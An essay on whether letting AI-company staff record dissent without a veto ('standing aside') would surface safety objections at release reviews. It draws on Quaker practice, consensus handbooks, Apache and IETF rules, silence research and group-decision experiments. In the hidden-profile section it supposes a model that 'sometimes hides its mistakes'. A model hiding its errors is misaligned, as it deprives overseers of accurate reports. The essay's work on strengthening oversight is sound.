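# Recorded dissent without a veto: would a stand-aside option bring out staff objections to AI deployments?

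## What standing aside means, and why staff keep quiet

In consensus decision-making, a group doesn't count votes but discusses and amends a proposal until everybody can at least accept it. Quaker meetings, co-operatives and protest networks work this way, and many of them let a member who disagrees *stand aside*, which means the disagreement is recorded and the decision goes ahead.

Companies that develop AI regularly hold a meeting or sign-off, here called the *release review*, to decide whether to deploy a new model, sometimes only to their own staff and sometimes to the public. Some of the people involved in the review, or close to it, may think that the model is unsafe or that nobody has tested it enough, and may keep that to themselves. A stand-aside option might bring out such concerns, because staff would have to do so little to use it. It might also produce objections that nobody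 reads. Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial at an AI developer, so the evidence has to come from consensus groups, laboratory experiments, the US central bank, nuclear regulation, spaceflight, diplomacy and intelligence, as well as the channels that AI developers already give their staff for raising concerns. In each case, it matters whether more objections appeared, whether anyone had to answer them, and whether they changed anything.

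### Four responses to a proposal

The *Short guide to consensus decision making* from Seeds for Change, a British co-operative that trains campaign groups, lists four common responses to a proposal. Someone who *agrees* supports the proposal and will help to carry it out. Someone with a *reservation* accepts the proposal and may well work on it, but wants the group to know about a concern. Someone who *stands aside* objects and will not help, but lets the others proceed. A *block*, meant for fundamental objections, stops the proposal, and in some groups a member who blocks is in effect threatening to leave.

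Groups differ on whether standing aside includes refusing to help with the work. *Gradients of Agreement*, a scale from the consulting firm Community at Work, has eight steps from "I like it" to "I veto this proposal". On that scale, a person who stands aside dislikes the proposal but does not want to hold up the group, and refusing to help is a separate, stronger step. To cover both usages, standing aside can be defined as disagreeing with a proposal, having the disagreement recorded, and letting the proposal go ahead, often without helping to carry it out. *Recorded dissent* is a broader term for any disagreement that enters the official record of a decision that goes ahead anyway.

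Two details in the Seeds for Change guide would cause trouble at a company. The guide lets people stand aside from a decision they like because they lack the time or energy to support it. That does no harm in a housing co-operative, but in a release review, a later reader of the record could not tell whether someone had a safety objection or was too busy. So a stand-aside there would need a reason attached. Seeds for Change also warns that some proposals, such as a health and safety policy, work only if everyone carries them out. An AI developer would have the same problem if the person standing aside were due to monitor the model after launch.

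Standing aside is easy to confuse with abstaining, anonymous reporting and whistleblowing. On the Community at Work scale, a person who abstains has no opinion, whereas a person who stands aside has an unfavourable one. An anonymous report hides the writer's name and usually goes to a compliance office or an ombudsman at a time of the writer's choosing. A stand-aside carries a name and reaches the decision-makers while they are deciding. They can ask the dissenter what is wrong, which they cannot easily do with an anonymous note, but they can also hold the objection against that person. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing, often to a regulator or a journalist, and a tester who thinks a model needs two more weeks of evaluation may not be alleging any.

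The largest difference between a consensus group and an AI developer is who can veto a decision. Members of a consensus group can, and one who stands aside chooses not to. Few employees of an AI developer have a veto. They can argue, ask for a delay, refuse to work on the release or resign, but managers decide. A stand-aside option would therefore give staff a way to record an objection in addition to what they can already do, rather than an alternative to blocking the release.

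A stand-aside option is less dangerous where staff have no veto than in a group where everyone can block, though some danger remains. The hoped-for effect is *surfacing*, in which someone voices an objection they would otherwise have kept private. The unwanted effect is *substitution*, in which someone who would have pressed for delay stands aside instead. Which effect is larger depends on why people are silent now.

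### Fear and futility

By 1970, psychologists were studying people's reluctance to pass on bad news, which they named the "mum effect". In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) shifted the focus from individuals to workplaces, asking why most employees in many organisations withhold what they know about problems. They argued that employees come to share two beliefs, that speaking up is dangerous and that it makes no difference. We can call these beliefs *fear* and *futility*.

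*Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken's shorter account of the same theory, begins with managers. People dislike criticism, and they find it less accurate and more threatening when it comes from below. Some managers also assume that employees are self-interested, that senior management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of health. These managers centralise decisions and respond to objections with denial. Employees then discuss what they have seen, and can reach conclusions that keep them quiet even if the conclusions are wrong. If somebody dissents and soon afterwards misses a promotion, colleagues may conclude that the dissent was the cause, and the story spreads. If managers ignore a few comments on one policy, employees may decide that managers ignore all comments.

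Staff can therefore remain afraid to object after the reason for their fear has gone, or when there never was one. If a researcher left an AI developer shortly after a dispute over a release, the remaining staff could conclude that dissent is punished, whatever the real reason for leaving. They might then doubt a promise from management that nobody will suffer for standing aside.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 part-time MBA students who worked full-time in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries. Of the 40, 34 (85%) had at some point felt unable to raise an issue with a superior although they thought it important. Only about half were generally comfortable speaking up. They often avoided subjects that a release review would cover: 35% had kept quiet about problems with how the organisation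 worked or performed, 22.5% about disagreement with company policies or decisions, and 20% about ethics or fairness.

The researchers then sorted the reasons, and most people gave more than one:

| Reason for silence | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Being labelled or viewed negatively | 30% |
| Damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Futility | 25% |
| Retaliation or punishment | 22.5% |
| Harming someone else | 20% |

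The gap between 30% and 22.5% is three people in this sample, so the ranking deserves little weight. The range of worries is more informative. Formal punishment, which a no-retaliation policy addresses, was one of several, and more people mentioned their reputation. Interviewees feared the consequences of being called a "troublemaker" or "complainer". Milliken and colleagues suggest that co-workers stop trusting a person with such a label, leave them out of discussions and stop co-operating with them. The person's work then suffers and promotion becomes less likely, even if no manager decides to punish them. They present this sequence as speculative, although several interviewees described parts of it. One described her investment bank as consensus-oriented and said "your power comes from whether people see you as agreeable". A company that adopts a tool from consensus groups may also introduce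 this pressure to be agreeable.

The interviewees were fairly young and were recalling past events. Milliken and colleagues suspect that silence was more common than they found, because MBA students like to think of themselves as people who speak up. Twenty-six of the 34 believed that colleagues knew of the same problem and were just as uncomfortable about raising it.

Some staff hold back because speaking up seems improper, even if they don't feel afraid. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) ran four studies, starting with interviews at a large corporation, and found that people held back even suggestions plainly meant to help the company. They argue that this silence comes from taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or improper. In a passage quoted in Ragan's trade-press article *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, they write that "voice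 seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place".

They developed survey measures for five such beliefs, and Knoll, Neves and colleagues, in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, reproduce sample questions for each. The beliefs run roughly as follows:

- People who helped to create something will take offence at suggestions for changing it.
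- Nobody should speak without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should raise a problem in front of the boss's own boss.
- The boss should hear it in private before the group does.
- Pointing out problems is bad for a career.

Nearly all of these apply at once in a release review. The team that built the model is likely to be there, senior managers are listening, and the evidence of danger may be a few worrying test results with no proposed fix. The rule about solid data may do the most harm, because the objection to a release is often that the data are not yet solid. A person who follows the rule will wait to object until they have evidence that only delaying the release would produce.

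Knoll and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organisations to see whether people who work together share these beliefs. They do to some degree, with about 23% of the variation lying between teams. The researchers also measured silence out of resignation and silence out of fear separately, and these correspond closely to futility and fear. With the openness of the team's manager and the general climate held constant, a one-point rise in the beliefs went with 0.59 points more fearful silence and 0.42 points more resigned silence. An open manager made more difference to resignation than to fear. People who reported one kind of silence tended to report the other too (a correlation of 0.66), so a company's staff are unlikely to be only afraid or only resigned.

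Larger reviews still support treating speaking up and staying silent separately. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) pooled earlier research and found that the two are only weakly related, with an average correlation of −0.15. If one were the absence of the other, the figure would be close to −1. An engineer can raise ten problems and keep quiet about an eleventh. How much people spoke up depended more on whether they expected to have an impact, while how much they held back depended more on psychological safety, the sense that one can take a risk in front of colleagues without suffering for it. The same pattern appeared when the researchers followed a panel of employees for six months. *When Is Silence Golden?* (Hao, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), which covered 168 samples and 63,134 employees, similarly found that safety was important in explaining silence,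 while factors such as autonomy were important in explaining voice.

To address the whole problem, a stand-aside option would need both protection from retaliation and a rule that someone must respond to objections. Protection should reduce what people withhold, but it gives them little reason to think that anyone will act. A response rule gives them that reason but does little for someone who is frightened.

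Peng (2026), in *Mapping the Recent Evidence on Employee Silence*, reviewed 93 studies published between 2020 and 2025 and found that abusive supervisors, incivility and unfair treatment predicted silence more consistently than personality did. This favours changing working conditions over hiring people who are more willing to speak up. However, 85 of the studies were quantitative, most of them surveys in which employees described themselves at a single point in time. Such surveys can show that silence and bad management occur together, but not what would happen if a company added a step to its release review.

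Counting stand-asides could also overstate how many objections the option brings out. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns and Potential Relationships of Organizational Silence Types Among Clinical Nurses*, brought together 19 reports of interviews with nurses, whose silence can injure patients. The nurses' reasons were much like those of the MBA students: they expected harm, thought speaking up was futile or wanted to protect working relationships. But some nurses who seemed silent had only waited for a better moment or gone through somebody else. If an AI developer introduced stand-asides and counted twenty in the first year, some might be concerns that staff would previously have raised informally. Those concerns would be easier to trace than before, which has some value, but the option would not have brought them out.

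### A simple model of the choice

A little arithmetic helps to show when a stand-aside option would bring out a concern and when it would dilute one. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to data. Suppose that an employee thinks a release should wait. Silence scores zero. Pressing for delay pays if

pV + r > o + f

and standing aside pays if

qV + r > f

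V is the value the employee places on changing the outcome. The chance of changing it is p if the employee presses the objection and q if they stand aside. Being on record is worth r, perhaps for reasons of conscience or later vindication. The harm from being seen as an obstructor is o, and the harm from retaliation is f. Futility means a low p or q, and fear means a high o or f. If pressing and standing aside are both better than staying silent, the employee chooses the better of the two.

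The first row of the table uses V = 10, p = 0.3, q = 0.1, r = 0.5, o = 4 and f = 1, and each later row changes one of these values.

| Case | Pressing for delay | Standing aside | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | −1.5 | +0.5 | Stands aside; would otherwise have been silent |
| Retaliation costs more (f = 2) | −2.5 | −0.5 | Silent |
| Standing aside rarely works (q = 0.02) | −1.5 | −0.3 | Silent |
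| Obstructors pay less (o = 2.2) | +0.3 | +0.5 | Stands aside; would otherwise have pressed |

The first row shows surfacing and the last shows substitution. With the other values fixed, an employee whose o is below 2 presses for delay whether or not the option exists. If o is between 2 and 2.5, the employee would press for delay without the option but stands aside with it. Above 2.5, the employee would stay silent without the option but stands aside with it. Substitution is therefore a risk among people who were only just willing to press for delay.

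Each surfaced concern adds a 0.1 chance of changing a decision, while each substitution takes away 0.2, the difference between p and q, so the company needs two surfaced concerns to make up for every substitution. If q rises to 0.2, more people will substitute, because standing aside is now more likely to change the decision. But each substitution then takes away only 0.1 and each surfaced concern adds 0.2, so one surfaced concern makes up for two substitutions. The number to raise is therefore q, and one possible way to raise it is a *duty to reply*, a rule that a named person must answer a recorded dissent in writing by a deadline. In the third row of the table, the employee would start to stand aside once q passed 0.05.

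At the starting values, standing aside is worth only 0.5, and an employee who overestimates the danger of retaliation by more than half goes back to silence. Morrison and Milliken describe how office gossip produces such errors. The model also makes the generous assumption that nobody sees a person who stands aside as an obstructor. If standing aside brought even an eighth of the cost o, the whole gain would disappear. The evidence on labels therefore counts against the proposal more than the evidence on punishment does, especially since a company can forbid managers to demote a dissenter but can hardly stop colleagues from finding that person tiresome. Both *Sounds of Silence* and the interview study accordingly recommend channels that hide the speaker's identity, which a signed stand-aside does not do.

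Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to stay silent to an expected-utility calculation, but object that the comparison leaves out emotion, because frightened people remember the occasions that justify their fear. The unspoken rules that Detert and Edmondson describe may also keep employees quiet before they have weighed anything. A formal option could help here in a way that such a calculation leaves out. If the chair of a release review asked each person in turn whether they agreed, had a reservation or stood aside, anyone who objected would be answering a question rather than interrupting. This is a conjecture, and there is some evidence against it. Knoll and colleagues point to earlier studies of employees who had a channel for speaking up but still found it futile or were too afraid to use it.

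## How consensus groups use the stand-aside

### Four kinds of dissent in a Quaker meeting

Quakers have made decisions without voting for about three centuries. At a meeting for business, a chair called the *clerk* listens to the discussion, judges what decision it has reached, and proposes a *minute*, a short written statement of that decision. If the members accept the minute, the decision is made.

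What happens when somebody does not accept it interested a Jesuit, Michael Sheeran, because Catholic groups had tried to revive a similar method and kept failing through mistrust and self-interest. Sheeran (1983), in *Beyond Majority Rule*, drew on two years of observing Quaker meetings around Philadelphia, from 1973 to 1975, and on interviews with about 150 members. According to Quaker folklore, a single objector can stop a meeting. Sheeran found a range of milder and stronger responses:

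| What the dissenter does | When members did this | What the meeting usually did |
|---|---|---|
| Says "I disagree but do not wish to stand in the way" | The objection seemed too small to stop the group, or they trusted the group's judgement above their own | Went ahead at once |
| Asks the clerk to minute them as opposed | They wanted the disagreement in writing but did not want to prevent the decision | Went ahead, more hesitantly |
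| Says they are "unable to unite" with the proposal | The objection was too basic to let the meeting proceed | Delayed |
| Stays away | They would have felt bound to object if they had come | Could still go ahead |

Most dissent took the mildest form, in which members withdrew their opposition without having to pretend they agreed. They knew they could have delayed the decision and had chosen not to, and Sheeran found that they tended to feel some duty to make the decision work. In this they were more like people with a reservation than people who stand aside and refuse to help.

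The chance to withdraw also affected what members said beforehand. Some criticised a proposal especially harshly because they knew they could withdraw their opposition if the group went ahead anyway, and so avoid a lasting split. In this sense the option brought out objections, but from people who were already willing to speak. Sheeran does not show that it also led silent members to speak up.

In 1975, a clerk skipped this step during a dispute over the regional budget. Members of one local meeting objected that the budget had grown every year for ten years, and that to pay their share they would have to dismiss their only full-time employee. Several hundred people were present and it was getting late. The clerk declared the budget approved and left only the division of the costs for another day. Somebody called out that a number of them did not approve. Some weeks later the objectors told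 Sheeran that they were content with the outcome. They had only wanted to put others on notice, not to block the budget. But the clerk had given them no chance to withdraw, and months afterwards many Quakers still had strong opinions about the episode. The chair of a release review would make the same mistake by announcing the decision before asking for stand-asides.

Asking to be recorded in the minutes as opposed had once been fairly common among Quakers, but by the 1970s many had never heard of it. Sheeran's main example comes from the board of Pendle Hill, a Quaker study centre for adults, which had to decide whether unmarried students and staff could live together. The board declined to approve of the practice but let administrators allow exceptions. One member asked the clerk to record his name in dissent. The clerk had to explain to some members that this was allowed, and four more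 then asked to add their names. None of the five wanted to stop the decision, and it went ahead.

Five people were named where there might have been one or none, so recording dissent seems to have brought out objections, though the four may already have voiced their doubts in the discussion. The names did not change the policy, but they made it look tentative, and Sheeran suggests that this may be why other Quakers criticised it less than one might have expected. A company could come to value recorded dissent for the same reason, as proof that it had agonised over a release, without changing the release. Sheeran warns that such cases were extremely rare, so his evidence on how meetings react to them is limited.

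If a member could not agree to a proposal, the meeting normally postponed it, and respected members talked to the objector in the meantime to find out why. Often the next meeting could agree. Sometimes the group had changed a detail, and sometimes the objector now stood aside because people they trusted had understood the objection, thought it through and still disagreed. This somewhat supports a duty to reply, since a careful answer could satisfy objectors even when they didn't get what they wanted.

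Sheeran also observed substitution. When time was short or an objection seemed frivolous, the clerk or another member might ask the objector to withdraw or settle for being minuted as opposed. In the previous section's simple model, dissenters chose the milder option themselves, but here people who wanted to move on proposed it to them. Managers with a launch date could likewise suggest a stand-aside to staff who object.

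How long a meeting would wait depended on how much principle was at stake, how many people objected, how urgent the matter was and how much the group respected the objector. The more urgent the decision, the better the objector's reputation had to be to delay it. A group that followed these standards would not wait long for a junior tester who raised doubts in the week before a launch.

### Butler and Rothstein's procedure

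Protest groups and co-operatives took up consensus without the worship. Seeds for Change's *Consensus Decision Making* lists among its users the protesters at the 1999 World Trade Organization meeting in Seattle and the Occupy camps of 2011 and 2012. Such groups often work informally, and newcomers can struggle to learn the rules. C.T. Butler met this problem in the Boston branch of the Pledge of Resistance, a protest network with more than 3,500 signatories, whose policy meetings often drew over a hundred people. He found no suitable training material and wrote his own. Butler and Rothstein (1987), in *On Conflict and Consensus*, call the result Formal Consensus, and it runs as follows:

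1. Members receive the proposal in writing, ideally well before the meeting. Somebody presents it, and the facilitator allows only questions that help people to understand it.
2. Members discuss the proposal as a whole, without letting one problem take over. The facilitator then calls for consensus by asking "Are there any unresolved concerns?" and waits in silence, for longer if the discussion was difficult. If nobody speaks, the proposal passes.
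3. If there are concerns, members state them and a scribe writes them up where everyone can see. The facilitator interrupts anyone who defends the proposal, judges a concern or tries to solve it.
4. The group sorts related concerns together and tries to resolve them, first in batches and then one at a time, with further calls for consensus.
5. If a concern survives all this, the group can send the proposal to a committee. Otherwise the facilitator asks the people who hold the concern whether they will stand aside. If they will, the proposal passes and the notetaker writes the concern into the record as part of the decision.
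6. If they will not, the proposal is blocked, provided that the concern rests on the group's shared principles. The whole group judges whether it does.

Butler and Rothstein worded the call for consensus with shy members in mind. They warn facilitators against asking "Does everyone agree?", because a person intimidated by strong support for a proposal would have to contradict the group. Asking about unresolved concerns invites that person to speak. Step 3 has a similar purpose. The scribe writes down vague feelings along with well-argued points, and nobody has to offer a solution. These rules contradict a belief Detert and Edmondson found among employees, that one should not speak up without solid data or a solution. The handbook reports no test of whether the wording or Step 3 brings out more concerns.

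The record in step 5 also lets a member bring an unresolved concern back to a later meeting, where the group must give it more discussion time. Members can reopen a resolved concern only if something new has happened. If an AI developer adopted this rule, a tester who stood aside because nobody had checked how a model behaved over long tasks would have the right to raise the subject again after launch, without first persuading a manager to put it on the agenda.

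The stand-aside comes last in this procedure, after the group has listed the concern, discussed it and failed to resolve it. A company that put a "stand aside" box on an approval form would be adopting the final step without the discussion that precedes it.

### Apache and the Internet Engineering Task Force

Some organisations that write software and technical standards have borrowed from the same tradition. The Apache Software Foundation supports open source projects whose members work together mainly by email. *How Apache Projects Use Consensus* (bimargulies, 2010), a post on the foundation's blog, describes the Quaker meeting as the best-known consensus process. In a meeting, a moderator can ask the room for objections and hear silence. A mailing list has no equivalent, so members of Apache projects use numbers to state their positions.

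Under the rules of the Apache Software Foundation, members vote +1 to support a proposal, −1 to oppose it, or a value in between to express a milder view. A vote of −0 means roughly "I won't get in the way, but I'd rather we didn't do this", and −0.9 means the voter strongly dislikes the proposal but still won't obstruct the others. A −1 on a code change is a veto that nobody can override, but only if the voter gives a technical reason, such as a security hole.

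Standing aside with a −0 vote takes very little effort, but the Apache Software Foundation's community guide describes the vote as disagreement from someone who offers no alternative and whose opinion is therefore "not that important". Anyone who uses −0 in this sense marks their own objection as minor. This would be a bad convention for safety concerns, because the person who notices that a model behaves strangely often doesn't know how to fix it.

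Apache has different rules for releasing a finished package, which is closer to deploying an AI system. Nobody can veto a release. It needs at least three votes in favour from the project's management committee, and more votes in favour than against. Under the rules, the community will generally cancel the vote if anyone identifies a serious problem, although in most cases the person managing the release makes the final decision. A vote against (−1) is therefore a recorded dissent without a veto, and by the foundation's account it can still stop a release if the reason is good enough. The foundation gives no figures on how often that happens.

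The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, puts more weight on the answer to an objection. Its working groups decide by "rough consensus", which allows a decision to go ahead over continuing objections. Resnick (2014) sets out what that should mean in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282), and credits Sheeran's book with inspiring some of the thinking. The group must address every objection but need not accommodate it. For example, if an engineer objects that a protocol is clumsier than an alternative, the others may reply that the alternative is untested and not worth the risk. If the group has really considered the objection, the chair can declare rough consensus. The chair must give the objector a reasoned explanation, and the objector can appeal.

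Resnick distinguishes between objections that a group has dismissed and objections that it has ignored. Suppose a few people warn that a protocol will congest the network, and nobody replies. Even if a hundred others then write that the document is ready, there is no consensus, because the question is still open. Objectors can't prevent consensus by numbers alone either. If one of them recruits a hundred colleagues to repeat a point the group has already answered, the chair can go ahead once it is clear that they have nothing to add.

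Under this approach, standing aside does not close an objection. A tired objector may say "Forget it, do what you want", and a chair may take that for agreement, but Resnick calls it capitulation. The group still has to answer the objection, even if the person who raised it has lost interest or left. At an AI developer, management would likewise have to answer an employee's concern even after the employee had stood aside or stopped pressing it.

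Resnick's document is advisory, and he wrote it partly because IETF groups were drifting into majority voting and leaving minority concerns unconsidered. It therefore describes a standard that people in the organisation often failed to meet. Resnick also disagrees with Butler and Rothstein, at least on the surface, about how to ask for objections. He recommends asking whether anyone cannot live with a choice, because he expects "Is everyone OK with choice A?" to draw so many complaints that the chair will think the group is deadlocked. Butler and Rothstein worry that a similar question will produce silence. They and Resnick probably had different people in mind. Engineers on a public mailing list may need a question that filters out matters of taste, while a nervous newcomer needs one that makes speaking easier. When a chair already senses agreement, Resnick's advice is nearly the same as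 theirs. The chair should ask whether anybody has concerns, without taking a poll first, because a large show of support can discourage the minority from speaking.

### How many stand-asides are too many

Many groups treat stand-asides as a warning about the proposal. The Open Group's *Overcoming Challenges*, a guide to consensus from a technology standards consortium, lets a dissenting delegate either declare reservations or stand aside to show "serious disagreement". Neither stops the motion, but if the guide's description is accurate, members often regard a stand-aside as a strong "nay vote" and usually amend the proposal to address it. The guide also lets people stand aside because they do not understand a proposal well enough, so its stand-asides have the same ambiguity as those of Seeds for Change.

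The consortium may also use "unanimity minus two", under which a proposal passes if no more than two members object. The two dissenters get a set time to win over a third, whose objection would block the proposal. The rule is meant for groups of five to nine, where two people are 22% to 40% of the members. The guide suggests allowing three objectors in a group of 10 to 14 and four in a group of 15 to 20, and being stricter when a decision is high-stakes or irreversible. Publicly releasing a model's weights seems irreversible, since nobody can recall them afterwards.

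Other groups treat a set number of stand-asides as a block. The IETF's steering group (the IESG), which approves documents before publication, comes close to this. Its members, called area directors, can hold up a document with a ballot called "Discuss". They can also choose "Abstain", which under the IESG's ballot procedures can mean that a director opposes the document but will not stand in the way of the others. The director is asked to explain why. Hardie (2006), in a message to an IETF mailing list, pointed out that abstentions count towards the total of which two-thirds must be favourable, so a large number of them sends a document back to its working group. A director who abstains therefore gives up the power to block the document alone but can still help to block it with others. If fifteen directors take part and ten must vote "yes" or "no objection", the document can pass with five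 abstentions but not with six.

The rules for the same ballot also allow a recorded dissent to replace a block. The IETF's guidance describes a director who changes from Discuss to Abstain as "holding one's nose", giving up the fight but wanting that on record. A 2011 message to the IETF's discussion list quotes voting procedures under which a director who cannot support a document, and cannot get co-operation from the working group, should switch to Abstain. Another participant had argued that Abstain was for objections that nobody could fix. The writer replied that, on this wording, the test is whether the working group is willing to fix them. If that reading is right, a working group can turn a block into a recorded dissent by refusing to address the objection.

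A threshold would give an AI developer's staff some of the power they lack as individuals, but the number of stand-asides alone can mislead. If three people in a release review stand aside over the same failed test, the company may have one problem to fix, but if each stands aside over a different test, the model probably isn't ready. One stand-aside from the engineer who must run the monitoring system may also matter more than several from people with no part in the launch.

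### The case against standing aside

Sociocracy is a method of running organisations in which a proposal passes when no member objects to it. Its supporters criticise standing aside. Sociocracy.info's *Stand Asides* contends that stand-asides "serve no purpose" in consensus decisions, because members are obliged to register any objections so that the group can use them to improve the proposal. It counts a member with no argument against the proposal as consenting, even without enthusiasm.

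The other complaint is about responsibility. *Consenting, Objecting and Stepping-Aside*, a post by a cohousing resident on a sociocracy forum, warns that people who step aside do not share in the decision and may later say "I told you so". The writer asks members to object if a proposal would harm the group's ability to pursue its aims, and otherwise to accept it as within their "range of tolerance". When a member's consent sounds half-hearted, the writer asks whether they are caving in to peer pressure.

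The first complaint assumes that an objection obliges the group to consider changing or dropping the proposal. That is true in a sociocratic group, but at a release review managers can hear an employee's objection and carry on. If everyone without a successful objection were then treated as having consented, the record would not show the disagreement, and somebody who later investigated an accident would find an apparently unanimous decision. The complaint is sound where people can stand aside before the discussion is over, because the group may then stop trying to improve the proposal. Butler and Rothstein's order of steps largely avoids that.

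By contrast, Sheeran observed that Quakers who withdrew their opposition tended to feel obliged to help the decision succeed. But they felt this partly because they could have stopped or delayed it. Staff who never had that power have less reason to feel responsible for the result, so the sociocratic warning about responsibility may apply more to a company than to a Quaker meeting. "I told you so" is also more useful in a company than in a cohousing community. If a deployed model causes harm, a dated note of who predicted it, and on what evidence, could help the developer decide which tests and people to trust next time.

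### Pressure to agree, even among equals

Consensus groups try hard to welcome disagreement but still find that members hide it. One Quaker told Sheeran that "the pressures on the dissenter are usually very strong". James Walker, a Quaker writer whom Sheeran quotes, observed that quiet members sometimes accept a decision they dislike because they are unwilling to speak up. A woman on a Quaker school's board knew that the board was about to invite parents of non-Quaker pupils to join it. She could have dissented in milder ways than blocking the decision, but she stayed at home instead, explaining to another member that she would have had to object. Everyone noticed her absence, and the board went ahead.

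The guides give similar warnings. Seeds for Change cautions that when a group reaches consensus easily, some people may not have felt safe enough to disagree. The Arizona Green Party's *On Consensus* gives two reasons why many people keep their concerns to themselves: they fear the disapproval of their boss or peers, and they do not want to be blamed for making the meeting longer. A stand-aside might help with the second reason, which is easy to overlook, because recording a sentence takes less time than reopening the debate.

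Quakers also have informal ways to discourage or encourage a speaker, which they call the "Philadelphia Treatment". If somebody speaks in a way others find out of place, the next speakers ignore the remarks, and people complain about them over coffee. But when a shy member makes a halting point, a respected member will often take it up, and others will thank the shy member afterwards. Sheeran thought members encouraged this way came to the next meeting more confident. In a release review, a senior researcher who took up a junior colleague's concern might do more to encourage the next objection than a written promise of protection would.

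All of this evidence is descriptive. Sheeran watched and interviewed people in one region, and most of the other sources are rules or handbooks, which describe how a method should work and tend to come from people who favour it. None of these sources compares groups that have a stand-aside option with similar groups that don't, so they cannot show how many objections the option brings out.

Members of these groups are also near-equals, with no bosses. Sheeran reproduces a list of Quaker principles that includes "nobody outranks anybody". He found that reputation counted for a good deal, but a Quaker who annoyed the clerk did not risk a salary. Butler and Rothstein name outside hierarchies among the impediments to consensus, because someone outside the process can use their rank to overturn it. Sheeran doubted that corporate boards practised anything like Quaker unity. A Quaker who had served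 on several boards told him that directors back the management unanimously until enough of them want to replace it, so a vote in favour may only mean that the doubters are too few to replace the management.

A stand-aside in a consensus group gets much of its influence from the member's power to block the proposal instead. Other members have a reason to amend a proposal for someone who could have stopped it, but that reason would be missing at an AI developer, where staff would have no veto. Among these groups, Apache's release votes come closest to an employee's situation, because an objector there has no veto either. Apache contributors stop faulty releases because they share a custom of taking serious problems seriously, and they do not depend on the release manager for their jobs.

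## What experiments show about dissent in groups

In experiments, psychologists and economists can make the comparisons between groups that Sheeran could not, because they assign people to groups and set the rules. But experiments are less realistic, since the participants are usually students or volunteers, and nobody's career depends on what they say.

The experiments in this section test parts of the argument separately: whether one dissenter encourages others, whether dissent improves a decision even when the dissenter is wrong, and whether people speak more when they can block a decision. None of them let participants record a disagreement that could not stop the decision. A workplace survey and older research on fairness bear on what people do when managers ask for their views and then ignore them.

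### Does one dissenter encourage others?

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of several lines matched another in length. The answer was obvious, but the other people in the room were working for Asch, and on some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer aloud. The real participant gave that answer too in about a third of those rounds.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment and got an error rate of 33%, in line with Asch's. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in a register of replication attempts, lists one other replication, from Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2019, with a rate of 35.4%. When Franzen and Mader paid participants for correct answers, so that conforming lost them money, the rate fell to 25%. They also asked for political opinions, and participants conformed 38% of the time. That figure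 is more relevant to a release review, because reviewers can't check the answer by looking, as participants comparing lines could.

The pressure weakens when one person disagrees openly. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, argues in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority's power lies in its unanimity. According to Nemeth, early experiments showed that a single challenge "actually liberates people", even if the challenger is wrong. Someone who thinks the third line is correct finds it easier to say so after another person has chosen the second. Similarly, a tester who is worried about how a model behaves over long tasks might speak up after a colleague has stood aside over something unrelated. The Quaker board at Pendle Hill fits this pattern, because after one member asked the clerk to record his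 name, four others added theirs.

People can only gain courage from an ally they know about. If every reviewer fills in a form alone and the company publishes the answers after launch, nobody learns in time that others share their objections. A private form does keep reviewers from hearing the majority before they answer. Going round the table aloud could be worse than a private form if the senior people speak first and all agree, because later speakers would then face a unanimous majority, as in Asch's experiment.

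Asch's participants also differed from employees in two ways. They could see the right answer, whereas an employee with doubts about a model may not be sure the doubts are justified. And they faced embarrassment, but had no manager who would later decide whether to promote them. An ally makes a dissenting employee less conspicuous, but the manager can still remember that both of them objected.

### Can a mistaken objection help?

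If a company makes objecting easy, some of the objections will be mistaken. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested whether such objections do any good. They asked groups of three students in Munich to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as good concentration over long periods or a reputation as a know-it-all. The best candidate had seven good attributes and three bad ones, and the other three had four good and six bad.

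No student saw the whole list. The researchers told all three students every good point of the weaker candidates, but divided the six bad points among them, two each. They did roughly the reverse for the best candidate, so each student knew three good points and three bad ones. The best candidate therefore looked like the worst of the four to each student, and the group could discover the mistake only by putting their facts together. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*.

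The students studied their facts alone and privately named a favourite. The researchers then grouped them according to these favourites, and each group had to decide unanimously. For comparison, some groups received all the facts at the start.

| Members' favourites before the discussion | Groups | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same weaker candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
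| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Members had all the facts from the start | 19 | 19 (100%) |

Groups did better when their members disagreed at the start, even if nobody favoured the best candidate. Groups with some disagreement talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with about 15 minutes and 54% in groups without any. In one group that agreed from the start, the students compared favourites and chose the candidate they all preferred without mentioning any facts. Groups arguing over two weaker candidates were also likely to mention facts about the best one, and the researchers' analysis suggests that this explains the benefit.

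A release review can easily have a hidden profile. One team may know that a model sometimes hides its mistakes, another that customers will run it unsupervised, and a third that the monitoring system misses short conversations. Each fact may look tolerable on its own. Even if somebody objects to the release for a poor reason, the discussion that follows may bring the three facts together.

The evidence that mistaken dissent helps is thin, however. If one more of the 28 agreeing groups had chosen correctly, the difference between 7% and 26% would no longer have been statistically significant. In earlier work, Garold Stasser and William Titus, who introduced the hidden-profile task in 1985, found that groups with conflicting information did no better than the others (12% chose correctly, against 24%). Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that this was because only about a quarter of those groups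 disagreed in the way Stasser and Titus intended. But in a 2002 experiment by several members of the Schulz-Hardt team, groups with a lone dissenter chose correctly only 5% of the time, against 0% for groups that agreed. The evidence that groups benefit from having a member who is right is much stronger, although the researchers could not assign people to groups entirely at random, because they had to use whichever students happened to prefer the best candidate.

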